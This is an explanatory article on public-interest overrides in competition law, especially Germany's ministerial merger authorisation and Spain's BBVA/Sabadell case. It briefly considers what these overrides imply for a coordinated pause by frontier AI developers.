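# Public-interest overrides in competition law and what they imply for AI risk

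## What is a public-interest override in competition law?

A public-interest override is a legal power to decide a case differently than competition law alone would require, in order to serve another goal. For example, a government with this power can allow two banks to merge because it fears that one will collapse, or block the sale of a newspaper even though the competition authority has no objection. The goals vary by country but often include jobs, national security, media plurality and financial stability. Overrides are relevant to AI because some precautions that AI companies might take together would reduce competition between them.

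### Merger control and the cartel ban

Merger control is the official review of a merger, before or after completion, to see whether it would harm competition. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) assesses whether the merger will bring a "substantial lessening of competition", a statutory test quoted in Reader's *Extending ‘National Security’ in Merger Control and Investment*. Officials work out which companies the merging firms compete with, how many rivals would remain, and whether customers would pay more or get worse products.

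They also consider a merger's effects along the supply chain. *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026), a background note by the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of the chip company NVIDIA's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Arm licenses its designs to many of NVIDIA's competitors, and the CMA feared that NVIDIA would restrict or degrade their access to those designs after the purchase. NVIDIA abandoned the purchase. Where the problem is narrower, an authority may clear a merger on the condition that the companies take a specific step, such as selling a factory or a brand.

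The ban on anticompetitive agreements, or cartel ban, applies to companies that remain separate but make decisions together. In the United States it rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to the OECD note, agreements between rivals on prices, output, customers or territories are among the most serious infringements, and authorities treat them as harmful in themselves. Authorities are more open to other kinds of cooperation. When telephone companies and equipment makers write a common technical standard, for instance, officials ask whether the cooperation is necessary for some identifiable gain and whether the companies still have room to compete.

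Under both rules, officials look for roughly the same thing, harm to buyers. This standard is usually called consumer welfare. Kokkoris (2023), in *Public Interest and Non-Price Considerations in Merger Control*, traces its rise in European practice after reforms announced in 2002. Kokkoris also reports criticisms that the term has no settled meaning and that it draws attention to measurable price rises and away from innovation and product quality, but still thinks economic efficiency should remain the main concern.

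Even a generous reading of consumer welfare leaves out a good deal. If a competitor buys a bank that is about to fail, borrowers have one lender fewer, which is a competition problem. Merger control has a "failing firm" defence, which depends on what would have happened without the merger, but its conditions are strict and don't take into account the panic that might spread to other banks. Officials may even count job losses as a benefit when a merged company cuts its costs by shutting a duplicate plant and passes some of the saving on to customers. With a dangerous technology, the people at risk may be neither its buyers nor its sellers, so a review of the market would omit their losses while counting the output lost under an arrangement that keeps the technology off the market.

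Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, might come to believe that their next models would be dangerous. A company that holds back alone may lose its customers to the others, so they might agree to a coordinated pause, in which all of them delay or limit the training, testing or release of such models. To a competition lawyer, this may look like rivals agreeing to restrict output, and American courts have a long record of mostly ruling against such agreements. The suspicion would be reasonable, since companies in an expensive race have commercial reasons to want a pause, whatever they also believe about the danger. An appeal to security would not settle the matter, because according to the OECD note, claims of strategic necessity cannot justify price fixing or market allocation within competition law. If a pause were unlawful but worth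 having, permission would have to come from somewhere else.

### Three things that resemble an override

A public-interest override allows a goal other than competition to change the result that competition law would otherwise lead to. Efficiency defences, foreign-investment screening and sector regulation can superficially resemble overrides.

An efficiency defence works within the competition test. The companies admit that their deal removes some competition but argue that customers will gain more than they lose. In merger cases they must show that the gain depends on the merger, that officials can verify it, and that consumers will probably share in it. Security arguments sometimes succeed this way. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket-launch businesses, the only two offering medium-to-heavy launches to the American government. The Department of Defense supported the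 plan on national security grounds and argued that it would improve reliability. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal competition authorities, found the efficiencies credible and cleared the venture with limits on the exchange of sensitive information. This was formally not an override, because the commission reached its own decision under its own test. The distinction was less clear in practice because, according to the OECD note, challenging the deal in court without the department's support would have been difficult.

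Foreign-investment screening examines whether a foreign buyer of, say, a port or a chip factory would endanger national security. Most OECD countries do this under a separate statute that runs alongside merger control. Reader points out that screening also covers transactions that are not mergers, such as a new plant on an empty site or a sale of bare assets. A screening body can block a purchase that the competition authority has cleared, but it cannot approve a merger that the authority has prohibited, so screening does not help anyone who wants permission to do something competition law forbids.

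Sector regulation is the set of standing rules for an industry, such as how much capital a bank must hold or how an electricity company must run its grid. These rules bind a company whether or not it ever merges or makes an agreement with a rival. Sector regulation gets confused with an override because some countries also give the sector regulator a say over mergers on public-interest grounds. A regulator with that power holds an override in addition to its ordinary work.

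### Derogations, exemptions and interventions

The OECD note sorts the legal routes into three groups. It does so for national security, but the scheme serves for other goals too.

A derogation sets aside competition law. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states do this where the production or trade of arms requires it, and the EU's Court of Justice has read the article narrowly. India and Israel allow exemptions on broader grounds. India's government may exempt companies or conduct from the Competition Act for national security or in the public interest. Israel's economy minister may exempt mergers and other restrictive arrangements for reasons of foreign policy or state security. The Israeli government is known to have used this power only once, in 2015, for arrangements over the offshore gas fields on which the country's energy supply depends.

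Legislators write exemptions in advance for a defined kind of conduct and attach a procedure to them. The US Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies a limited antitrust defence for actions taken under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

Each intervention concerns a single merger. Usually, a minister or cabinet may weigh another goal after the competition authority has reviewed the merger. In France, the economy minister may take over a case after the authority's decision and decide it again on grounds such as industrial development, international competitiveness or employment. In Spain, the economy minister may refer a merger to the Council of Ministers, the Spanish cabinet, if the authority has prohibited it or has cleared it subject to commitments from the companies. In Cyprus, the commerce minister may declare a merger to be of major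 public interest and send it to the Cypriot Council of Ministers, which may approve or reject it regardless of the authority's conclusion.

South Africa and Kenya fit the scheme less neatly. Their competition authorities must weigh listed public-interest factors, including employment, as part of their own review, so nobody intervenes from outside.

Powers of this general sort are widespread. Reader surveyed 75 merger regimes in 2016 and estimated that 88% had at least one public-interest criterion, although four in five judged mergers mainly on competition. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2017) records that its member countries rarely decide mergers on such grounds, while emerging economies do so more often. Pelides, Pelides and Efthymiadis (2026) write in *Merger Control 2026* that the Cypriot power has "very rarely been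 used". In France, ten years passed before a minister used the current power.

### Five questions for comparing systems

Rules that look alike on paper can work very differently, and the differences come out in the answers to five questions:

1. Who decides?
2. On which grounds?
3. Can the override permit what competition law forbids, or can it only forbid?
4. What conditions and time limits apply?
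5. What can a court check?

A Spanish bank's takeover bid shows why each of them matters. In May 2024 BBVA, one of Spain's largest banks, announced a bid for a smaller competitor, Banco Sabadell. The Spanish competition authority, the CNMC, cleared it on 30 April 2025 after BBVA offered commitments. When announcing the clearance, CNMC (2025) warned that its authorisation was "not final" because the minister could still send the case to the cabinet, which the minister then did.

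So elected politicians made the final decision after an expert body had finished its analysis. The OECD's 2017 summary calls this division the "dual responsibilities model" and reports that most member countries follow it. The alternative is a single authority that weighs everything itself. Dividing the decision makes it easier to see which part rests on competition and which on politics, but the two bodies must coordinate their timetables and keep their conclusions consistent.

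Spain's cabinet had many grounds to choose from and relied on five: the aims of banking regulation, in particular finance for small and medium-sized businesses; worker protection; territorial cohesion; social policy, including affordable housing and the work of the banks' charitable foundations; and research and technological development. Cyprus has a shorter list. Mondaq's *Merger Control in Cyprus* gives it as public security, media pluralism and "principles of sound administration", the last of which could be read broadly. A broad ground lets a government respond to a danger that legislators did not foresee, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict, which companies dislike.

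The Spanish cabinet's power over mergers may not be only a power to permit, because the conditions it attaches can come close to a prohibition. According to the OECD note, the cabinet may confirm the competition authority's decision or authorise the merger, with or without conditions. The note describes no power to prohibit a merger that the authority has cleared. But the cabinet can make the authority's conditions stricter as well as softer, as The Diplomat in Spain reported at the time, and in June 2025 it made them much stricter for BBVA's bid for Sabadell. BBVA could buy Sabadell, but the two banks could not merge for three years. During that time they had to keep separate legal personality and separate assets, and Sabadell had to go on making its own decisions about credit, staff, branches and social work.

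According to the Government of Spain (2025), both banks had to report on their separate management before the three years ran out and submit a plan for the years after, and the cabinet could then extend the condition by two more years. French law instead limits the minister's time to act, allowing 25 working days after the competition authority's in-depth review to take over the case. The first time the minister used this power, it took no more than a day. On 14 June 2018 the French authority allowed the food company Cofigeo to buy the maker of William Saurin ready meals if it sold a production site and a brand, because it would otherwise own all the best-known names in tinned meals. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Acquisition of William Saurin* (2018) acknowledges the minister's decision to re-examine the deal, published the same day. The law firm CMS's *Contrôle des concentrations passage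 inédit en phase III* attributes the minister's decision to the circumstances of the sale, which followed the break-up of a parent group in disastrous financial condition.

Courts can use judicial review to check whether an official decision was lawful, but not whether it was wise. How much of a check this is depends on the standards the statute sets for the decision. When Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the gas exemption in 2016, it required weighty reasons for restricting competition. It acknowledged the harm to competition but upheld the exemption because of the security value of a reliable domestic energy supply. Kokkoris would keep the public interest out of merger control altogether and leave it to separate laws and other agencies, partly because of worries about this sort of review. On this view, mixing the two produces a merger test that companies cannot predict and courts struggle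 to apply. One objection is that separate laws work well for stopping a merger but less well for saving one, since the competition prohibition stays in force unless some law lifts it.

In the Spanish case, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings in July 2025, arguing that Spain's broad discretion restricted the free movement of capital without justification. BBVA's bid failed, but the dispute continued. *EU warns Spain over banking rules breach* (Aguado, 2026) reports that the Commission sent Spain a further formal letter on 4 June 2026, in which it found Spain's rules incompatible with EU law on banking supervision. Spain had two months to reply, after which the Commission could take it to the EU's highest court. The Spanish economy ministry said it was already preparing legislation to recognise the exclusive authority of the European Central Bank and the Bank of Spain to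 supervise bank mergers.

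## How does Germany's ministerial authorisation of mergers work?

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's federal competition authority, judges a merger only by its effect on competition. If it prohibits one, the companies can ask the federal economics minister to allow the merger anyway under section 42 of the Competition Act (GWB). This permission is called a ministerial authorisation. The minister cannot use section 42 to stop a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has cleared. Section 42 applies only to mergers, although a rule that Germany has since repealed let the minister permit some cartels as well.

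### What the minister has to decide

The minister may authorise a merger if its advantages to the economy as a whole outweigh the restraint of competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies it. A merger has such advantages if it helps to achieve the aims of government economic policy, according to *Die Ministererlaubnis im Rahmen der kartellrechtlichen Fusionskontrolle* (2015), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The Stability Act of 1967 names some of these aims: stable prices, high employment, balance in foreign trade and payments, and steady growth.

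Past cases have involved many other benefits, including secure energy supplies, medical care, research, technical know-how, a varied press and the rescue of companies that matter to the public. Cost savings can count only if someone besides the merging companies gains from them. The minister must also consider whether the merger would help the companies compete in markets abroad. Neither ground has a fixed list of acceptable aims, so an applicant can put forward a benefit that no earlier minister has considered.

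The minister may not authorise a merger that restrains competition so much that it endangers the market economy as a system, however large the merger's public benefit.

On the prevailing legal view, the minister must accept the Bundeskartellamt's findings of fact and law unless they are obviously implausible, speculative or contradictory. If the Bundeskartellamt has found that a merger would leave shoppers in one part of a city with too little choice of supermarket, the minister cannot reply that online grocers provide enough competition. But the minister can give the loss of choice less weight than the Bundeskartellamt did, and then decide whether a benefit that the Bundeskartellamt had no power to consider outweighs it.

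Formally, the minister must authorise a merger that meets the test. In practice, the test is so open that the minister has a lot of room in deciding whether a merger meets it. Each decision has to concern an individual case, so a minister could not, for example, announce in advance that all mergers between struggling hospitals may go ahead. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the power as a political correction to merger control, to be used sparingly so that the ordinary rules keep their priority.

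### From application to decision

Companies can apply for ministerial authorisation only after the Bundeskartellamt prohibits their merger, and they have one month to do so. They may also challenge the prohibition in court, before they apply or at the same time. If they do, the month does not begin until the prohibition is final. The ministry publishes the application in the Federal Gazette. It can then admit other companies and associations to the proceedings if the decision would substantially affect their interests, which is how competitors usually get involved.

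Before deciding, the minister must obtain an opinion from the Monopolies Commission, an independent expert body that advises the government on competition policy. The commission should deliver it within two months. The opinion assesses whether the public benefits are real and large enough, which the Bundeskartellamt did not consider. The minister can depart from the opinion but, since 2017, has had to give separate reasons for doing so.

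The governments of the federal states where the companies have their headquarters may also comment. A state government may disagree with the commission, because the jobs a merger saves may be in that state while customers across the country pay the higher prices.

The ministry must also hold a public hearing, unless all the parties agree to do without one.

The minister should decide within four months. Until the Bundestag, the federal parliament, changed the rules in 2017, a late decision had no particular consequences. Now a minister who misses the target must explain the delay to the Bundestag in writing. If the companies have received no decision after six months, their application fails automatically and the prohibition stands, though they can ask for an extension of up to two months.

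An authorisation may carry conditions, but not ones that would put the companies' conduct under continuing supervision. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this is meant to keep the government from steering whole industries through merger conditions, with promises of good behaviour replacing competition. A duty to sell a subsidiary is unproblematic because officials can check compliance once, whereas a duty to keep prices low for ten years would require them to monitor the company throughout. The Spanish cabinet's requirement that Banco Sabadell keep making its own decisions for three years after a takeover would be hard to reconcile with the German rule.

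### Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann

The best-known recent case began in 2014, when Edeka, Germany's largest food retailer, agreed to buy Kaiser's Tengelmann, a loss-making supermarket chain with about 450 stores and 16,000 employees, mostly in Berlin, around Munich and in North Rhine-Westphalia. The Bundeskartellamt prohibited the purchase on 1 April 2015 because it found that the merger would considerably worsen competition in many regional markets and city districts where a few chains already dominated. On 29 April the companies applied for a ministerial authorisation, the first such application in food retailing according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

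The companies argued mainly that the sale would protect jobs. The owner of Kaiser's Tengelmann wanted to leave the business and warned that without the sale the chain would be broken up and many stores would close. Edeka committed to keeping the workforce.

Showing that such a merger saves jobs is harder than it looks. When a supermarket closes, its customers go to other shops nearby, which may then need more staff. A buyer that already has stores, warehouses and offices in the same cities also has a reason to cut some of them after the merger, so jobs saved at the acquired chain may be lost elsewhere in the group. The merger's effect on jobs is the difference between total employment with and without it, across everyone affected, and nobody can observe what employment would have been without it.

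The Monopolies Commission advised against authorising the merger in August 2015 because it did not think the companies had shown public benefits that would outweigh the harm to competition. Sigmar Gabriel, then economics minister, nevertheless authorised it in March 2016, more than ten months after the application. He did not dispute that the merger would restrict competition but gave more weight to job security and the employees' collective rights. The commission's chairman, Daniel Zimmer, resigned in protest.

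Gabriel's conditions were mainly about employment. Before the merger could go ahead, Edeka had to sign collective agreements with the trade unions that protected the jobs at Kaiser's Tengelmann for at least five years. The conditions also restricted the transfer of stores to the independent shopkeepers who run many Edeka supermarkets, since the unions feared that employees at those stores would lose their agreed pay and their works councils. Collective agreements made the ban on continuing supervision easier to respect, because the ministry only had to check that Edeka had signed them and the unions could enforce them afterwards.

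Edeka's competitor Rewe, which had also offered to take over the chain, complained to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, as did other retailers. On 12 July 2016 the court suspended the authorisation while it considered the complaints, because on a first examination it thought the authorisation was unlawful.

The court based its decision partly on Gabriel's own conduct. In December 2015, while he was still deciding the case, he had held talks with the heads of Edeka and Tengelmann. Rewe had not taken part, and the ministry's files did not show what the participants had discussed. German administrative law requires officials to stay out of a case if there is good reason to doubt their impartiality, and the complainant doesn't have to prove actual bias. The court held that the talks gave grounds for such doubt. Gabriel rejected the accusation and said the court had the facts about the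 meetings wrong.

The court also objected to Gabriel's treatment of employment. The minister had considered the jobs at Kaiser's Tengelmann but had not properly examined how many jobs the merger might eliminate at Edeka, so nobody could tell whether it would save any overall. The court also held that preserving the employees' collective rights was not a public interest that could justify an authorisation.

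These objections went further than one might have expected from the statute. The GWB excludes a minister's assessment of the general economic situation and its development from judicial review. In 2015 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concluded from this that courts could review procedural errors but not the two broad grounds in section 42. A year later the Düsseldorf court did not substitute its own view of how much jobs were worth for Gabriel's, but it did examine whether he had collected the relevant facts and whether each interest was of a kind that could count. That is quite a demanding check, even if the final weighing remains political.

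The case never reached a final judgment. After months of negotiation, mediated at the end by former chancellor Gerhard Schröder, Edeka agreed to let Rewe have several dozen of the stores, mostly in Berlin. Rewe, the last complainant, withdrew its complaint in December 2016, the authorisation took effect, and Edeka took over the rest of the stores. The court's objections were never tested in a full trial, and no higher court decided whether they were correct.

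### Who can take the minister to court

Rewe could complain because the rule on standing, the right to bring a case, was generous. At that time, any company that the ministry had admitted to the proceedings could challenge an authorisation if the decision affected its economic interests. A competitor could also ask the court to suspend the authorisation without claiming that the minister had violated the competitor's own legal rights.

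In 2017 the Bundestag took away most competitors' ability to challenge an authorisation in court. Since then, a third party has been able to do so only if it claims a violation of its own rights. A company that expects to lose customers to a bigger competitor has an economic interest in the outcome but not usually a right to prevent it. The merging companies have no reason to challenge an authorisation they wanted, so one with serious legal faults might never come before a judge. The same reform added the deadlines and required ministers to explain any departure from the Monopolies Commission's advice, but it also gave courts fewer chances to check those explanations.

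The restriction has some justification. The Edeka dispute held up the sale of a failing chain for months while its employees waited to learn what would happen to them. Rewe had a strong bargaining position because it could keep the case going, and it dropped its complaint in return for stores. A competitor that sues is not necessarily defending the public. But a self-interested complaint can still be correct, and no one else had both the money and the motive to bring this one. Without it, the court would not have examined the meetings or the incomplete job figures.

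The next major amendment of the GWB, in 2021, moved the restriction from section 63 to section 73 but kept its substance.

The federal government now wants to remove the 2017 restriction on third parties' standing to challenge authorisations. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), its bill for a twelfth amendment of the GWB, describes the restriction as too far-reaching and would remove it by deleting the second sentence of section 73(2). The general rule on standing would then apply to authorisations again, and an effect on a third party's economic interests would be enough.

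The government justifies the change by pointing to how unusual the power is. An authorisation clears a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has expressly found harmful to competition. Companies seldom apply for one, but the decision usually has a large effect on the market concerned. The government concludes that the courts must have effective control and that the procedure must be highly transparent. It describes the change as a return to the position before 2017.

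The court's powers would stay much the same once a case reached it. The bill keeps the rule that the court cannot review the minister's assessment of the general economic situation, but a competitor could again argue that the minister was biased, ignored relevant facts or relied on an interest that does not qualify.

The bill would also allow a party that loses such a case in Düsseldorf to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice on a point of law without permission, which is currently required. This change would apply to all administrative cases under the GWB. The government points out that the Düsseldorf court has recently decided fewer than five contested cases of this kind a year, and that seeking permission often takes about as long as an appeal. If the change had been in force in 2016, it would have been easier to obtain a ruling from that federal court on the limits of ministerial authorisation,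 unless the parties had settled first.

The public hearing would remain compulsory unless all parties waive it, but it would be less formal. Noerr's *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier draft, expects competitors, customers and associations to be able to take an active part. Under the version the government sent to parliament, the Monopolies Commission would have a right to speak at the hearing and explain its opinion. The minister would thus have to hear the main contrary argument in public, with the applicants present, before deciding. The ministry would have to exclude the public if an open hearing would endanger public order or important business secrets.

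Under one change, by contrast, a company that joins the proceedings only because of its economic interests would have no right to see the ministry's files, and officials would decide how much to show it. The federal government says that this clarifies the law and avoids long disputes over business secrets. Yet omissions from the files were an important part of the case against Gabriel. A competitor is in a better position in court than before the ministry, but the authority could still refuse to release documents that it considers unnecessary for the case, and the competitor would have to ask the judges to overrule it.

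The government would also raise the maximum fee for an authorisation procedure to €100,000, partly to cover the administrative work and partly to emphasise that the procedure is exceptional. The higher fee is unlikely to deter companies of the size that usually apply by much.

The bill has moved quickly. The economics ministry published its draft on 4 June 2026, and the government's version followed on 15 July, according to *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, a comment by BDI, the country's main industry association. On 14 August the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and marked it as particularly urgent because of its new reporting duties on fuel prices, not its merger provisions. The Bundestag scheduled the first reading for 24 September, according to Hausding's *Kartellrechtsverfahren sollen effizienter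 und digitaler werden* (2026).

Expert witnesses disagreed about the reform as a whole when they testified to parliament in October (Jeglinski, 2026, *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*). The Bundestag had not passed the bill at that point. Until it does, a competitor in Rewe's position has to show that an authorisation violates its own rights before a court will hear its complaint.

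## How often has Germany used it, and did the promised benefits follow?

Since Germany introduced the power in 1973, companies have applied for ministerial authorisation 23 times and received it ten times. *Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2018) lists the first 22 applications. Ministers granted nine and refused six, and the companies withdrew the other seven. The tenth authorisation came in 2019, for a joint venture between the bearing makers Miba and Zollern. *Energieversorgungssicherheit als Gemeinwohl* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2023) still describes it as the latest case.

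Six of the ten authorisations came with conditions. A seventh, from 1977, allowed Thyssen to buy only part of the engineering company Hüller-Hille.

| Monopolies Commission's opinion | Authorised | Refused | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, wholly or in part | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Against | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| None before withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 7 | 23 |

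Ministers have never refused a merger that the commission supported, but most of their authorisations went against its advice. In the first case, VEBA/Gelsenberg in 1974, the minister decided without waiting for the commission's advice, and the commission wrote a critical opinion afterwards on its own initiative. When the two agreed, they could still differ on the details. For example, the commission would have let Thyssen buy 33% of Hüller-Hille, but the minister allowed 45%.

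Companies made 14 of the applications by 1990 and have made only nine since. This doesn't necessarily mean that politicians now interfere less with merger control, because they can also change the law. In July 2024 the Bundeskartellamt (2024) prohibited Heidelberg University Hospital from buying a majority of the university hospital in Mannheim. The state of Baden-Württemberg, which owns the Heidelberg hospital, planned to apply to the federal minister. It shelved the plan when the Bundestag passed a hospital reform that made the application unnecessary, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Bedeutung der Krankenhausreform des Bundes für die geplante Kooperation der Universitätsklinken* (2024).

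Under the reform, certain hospital mergers completed by the end of 2030 are exempt from merger control if the state's hospital planning authority confirms that they are necessary to improve care. The authority must consult the Bundeskartellamt but does not need its agreement. Heidelberg applied for this confirmation in January 2025 (Gesundheitsindustrie BW, 2025), and the decision fell to a ministry of the state that owns the hospital. Other buyers have also applied, including the hospital group Sana Kliniken, which wanted to take over a clinic in Weißensee (Sana Kliniken, 2026).

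### Which arguments have worked

The Monopolies Commission set out its requirements for a public-interest benefit in 1992. The benefit must reach beyond the merging companies, carry a lot of weight in the individual case and be open to concrete proof. The government must also have considered other ways of achieving it that would do less harm to competition. Ministers have usually been easier to persuade than the Commission. The table below covers the 22 applications up to 2018. In most of them, the applicants pleaded several grounds.

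| Ground | Applications that pleaded it | Authorisations that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving or creating jobs | 13 | At least 2 |
| International competitiveness | 11 | 4 |
| Rescuing a company, its know-how or its suppliers | 10 | 2 |
| Political and social reasons, such as press freedom or medical training | 10 | 4 |
| Security of supply | 8 | 3 |
| Cost savings | 7 | 0 |
| Importance of the industry to the economy | 6 | 2 |
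| Relief for public budgets | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of undoing a completed merger | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a company in its current management's spirit | 1 | 0 |

Protecting jobs was the most common argument for an exception, but the commission accepted it only once. In the 1970s and 1980s, the commission thought merger control should not try to cure unemployment caused by a temporary slump, but it found an exception conceivable for unemployment in regions with lasting economic problems.

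The security-of-supply argument succeeded only in energy mergers. Hospitals and food companies made it without success, while ministers treated it as decisive in all three energy mergers they authorised. The commission opposed all three, accepting that secure supply was a legitimate goal but not that it justified any of these mergers.

Both the commission and the ministers have always rejected cost savings as a reason to allow a merger. They also refused to count the expense of breaking up companies that had already merged. The law of the 1970s allowed companies to merge before review, so counting that expense would have let them merge first and then use it as a reason to stay together.

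### E.ON and Ruhrgas

In 2002 E.ON was one of Germany's two leading electricity suppliers. Ruhrgas was the country's largest gas importer, had the most extensive long-distance pipeline network there, and held about 5% of the Russian gas producer Gazprom. E.ON planned to buy two companies, Gelsenberg and Bergemann, whose shares would together give it a majority of the votes in Ruhrgas.

The Bundeskartellamt prohibited both purchases. Joining Ruhrgas with E.ON's regional gas companies would remove potential competition between them and strengthen Ruhrgas's existing dominance in wholesale gas. The Bundeskartellamt also expected E.ON and RWE, the other large electricity supplier, to become more dominant in sales to big industrial customers and municipal utilities. It did not think the remedies E.ON offered would prevent this.

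In its application for ministerial authorisation, E.ON claimed five benefits: a stronger Ruhrgas on foreign markets, a secure energy supply, long-term investment, jobs and support for climate policy. On energy security, it argued that Germany would depend more on distant suppliers as its gas use rose and European production fell. It said a richer Ruhrgas, free of shareholders who blocked its plans, could invest in pipelines and gas fields and bargain on more equal terms with exporting countries.

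Two economists supported this in reports that E.ON commissioned. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker considered what would happen if unrest in the Persian Gulf interrupted deliveries, and recommended closer cooperation with Russian companies and politicians. Hans-Werner Sinn argued that the German government could control a powerful national company more easily than a foreign one in a crisis such as a military conflict. He also thought Germany would have some leverage because pipelines crossed it to reach other countries.

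The Monopolies Commission accepted none of the five benefits. It found no sign that Germany's gas supply was in danger, and thought a bigger Ruhrgas with more money would mainly benefit Ruhrgas. It also wanted Germany to buy from a wider range of countries and criticised Weizsäcker's focus on Russia. One member, Winfried Haastert, dissented and accepted energy security as a sufficient reason.

Werner Müller, the economics minister, had declared a possible conflict of interest, so his state secretary, Alfred Tacke, decided the case and authorised the merger. Müller had been a senior manager at VEBA, one of the two companies that formed E.ON, and was receiving a pension from the E.ON group while the ministry considered the application.

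Tacke defined security of supply broadly, to include reasonable prices and enough gas for short peaks in demand. He reasoned that Russian gas would remain important because of Germany's location, so Germany had a "vital interest" in a functioning Russian gas industry. In his view, the merger would help pay for new infrastructure there and provide a large market for the gas. The authorisation required E.ON to sell several holdings. It also required a gas-release programme, which makes a dominant supplier sell some of its gas to other companies.

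Competitors complained to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which suspended the authorisation because of serious procedural errors. The ministry held a new hearing, changed the conditions slightly and confirmed the authorisation on the same grounds. The dispute then ended in an out-of-court settlement, as the Edeka case later did.

Müller returned to the energy industry in 2003. A year later Tacke joined what Budzinski and Stöhr describe as an E.ON subsidiary, whose supervisory board Müller chaired. Opposition politicians accused them of cronyism and corruption. Their new jobs do not prove that either man acted improperly during the case. But Müller had withdrawn to remove doubts about impartiality, and the decision then passed to Tacke, who still worked for him and was therefore a poor substitute for an independent official.

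### Miba and Zollern

In August 2019 the economics minister, Peter Altmaier, authorised a joint venture between Miba and Zollern in plain bearings, the metal sleeves in which the shafts of engines and turbines turn. The companies wanted to develop new coatings by combining Miba's sputtering, which deposits a thin film of metal in a vacuum, with Zollern's electroplating.

Altmaier accepted one public benefit, "know-how and innovation potential for the energy transition and sustainability". The Bundesregierung's *Umstände der Ministererlaubnis im Verfahren Miba/Zollern* (2019), which answers questions from members of parliament, explains that better bearings would help Germany reach its environmental goals. Altmaier thought the companies could achieve this only if each put all its bearing expertise into the joint venture. He gave little weight to the loss of competition.

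Altmaier rejected the argument about jobs. Zollern's managing director had warned in the press of consequences for German sites if the minister refused. But the companies had not shown that Zollern would give up its bearing business without the joint venture, so he could not assume that the jobs depended on it.

The environmental benefit was harder to test. When members of parliament asked what share of the companies' bearings went into renewable energy, the government replied that it could not say, because some of the products did not exist yet. Predictions about future research are difficult to disprove at the time a minister has to decide, as many predictions about AI would be.

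Altmaier tried to secure the benefit with a condition that Miba and Zollern invest €50 million in the joint venture within five years. The Monopolies Commission had advised against the authorisation. It thought that an investment duty of this kind was too vague and would break the ban on continuing supervision of a company's conduct. Altmaier gave separate reasons for departing from the commission's advice. This was the first authorisation since the Bundestag began to require such reasons.

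An investment target is also only a rough measure of the promised benefit. Companies can spend €50 million without developing a better bearing, and they might have spent some of it anyway.

By spring 2023, with more than a year of the investment period left, the authorisation had become controversial again. The *Braunschweiger Zeitung* ran a headline asking where the millions for Zollern's bearing company had gone, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published a long article on the search for the money. Budzinski and Stöhr cite both when they report growing doubts about whether the public benefits would materialise.

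Parliament has little power to settle such doubts. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Ministererlaubnis und Bundestag* (2021), the Bundestag has no right to monitor whether companies meet the conditions of an authorisation. Its members can question the government, which normally has to answer but may deposit business secrets in the Bundestag's secure document office. They have no right to see the documents themselves.

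### Did the benefits follow?

Stöhr and Budzinski looked back at the authorised mergers in *Ex-post Analyse der Ministererlaubnis-Fälle* (2019). According to their later summary, the promised benefits appeared after very few of the mergers, let alone because of them.

The second part of that test is much harder to apply than the first. Germany had no large failures of energy supply after E.ON took over Ruhrgas, but it had none before the merger either. The absence of failures therefore does not show that the merger achieved its main aim of making supply more secure.

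In their 2023 paper, Budzinski and Stöhr looked instead at how much Germany depended on a single supplier. Russia's share of German gas imports rose from about 40% in 2000 to 55.2% in 2020, while total imports also grew. Most of the Russian gas stopped coming after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Budzinski and Stöhr conclude that the authorisation was a mistake, because competing importers would probably have bought from more countries, whereas a dominant importer has reason to sign long contracts with a few suppliers.

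The evidence that the merger caused the dependence is weaker. Russia's share was already rising before 2002, as Budzinski and Stöhr acknowledge, and companies have published only fragments of the price and volume data that a direct test would need. The German government wanted a closer partnership with Russia and might have pursued it through other companies. Still, it seems clear that the merger did not provide the security Tacke expected, and that the Monopolies Commission's advice to diversify was better.

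The two earlier energy cases did not turn out much better. The first reorganised the oil industry around state-owned VEBA, and the second, a merger between VEBA and BP, effectively reversed this about five years later. In a 1992 review of its own experience, the economics ministry concluded that energy security had hardly mattered in either case. Ten years later, E.ON cited both authorisations as precedents.

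The clearest failure was a merger that the commission had supported. In 1981 the construction-machinery group IBH received permission to take over WIBAU, a struggling manufacturer, partly to save jobs. It was the only time the commission accepted the employment argument. After a short restructuring the merged company went bankrupt, and no jobs were saved. The private bank that had financed it also went bankrupt, and executives stood trial on charges including fraud and false accounting. Expert advice does not guarantee a good decision, particularly if the applicants' figures are false.

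Ten authorisations are too few to support a general estimate of how often an override works. They span 45 years and industries as different as aerospace and supermarkets, and nobody knows what would have happened to the companies without them. Researchers could make a better comparison by including the six refused mergers and checking whether the losses the companies predicted occurred. According to Budzinski and Stöhr, German authorities do not evaluate authorisations systematically, so much of the evidence comes from two economists who also object to most of the grounds in principle. Other researchers should check their findings, though these objections are not a reason to dismiss them.

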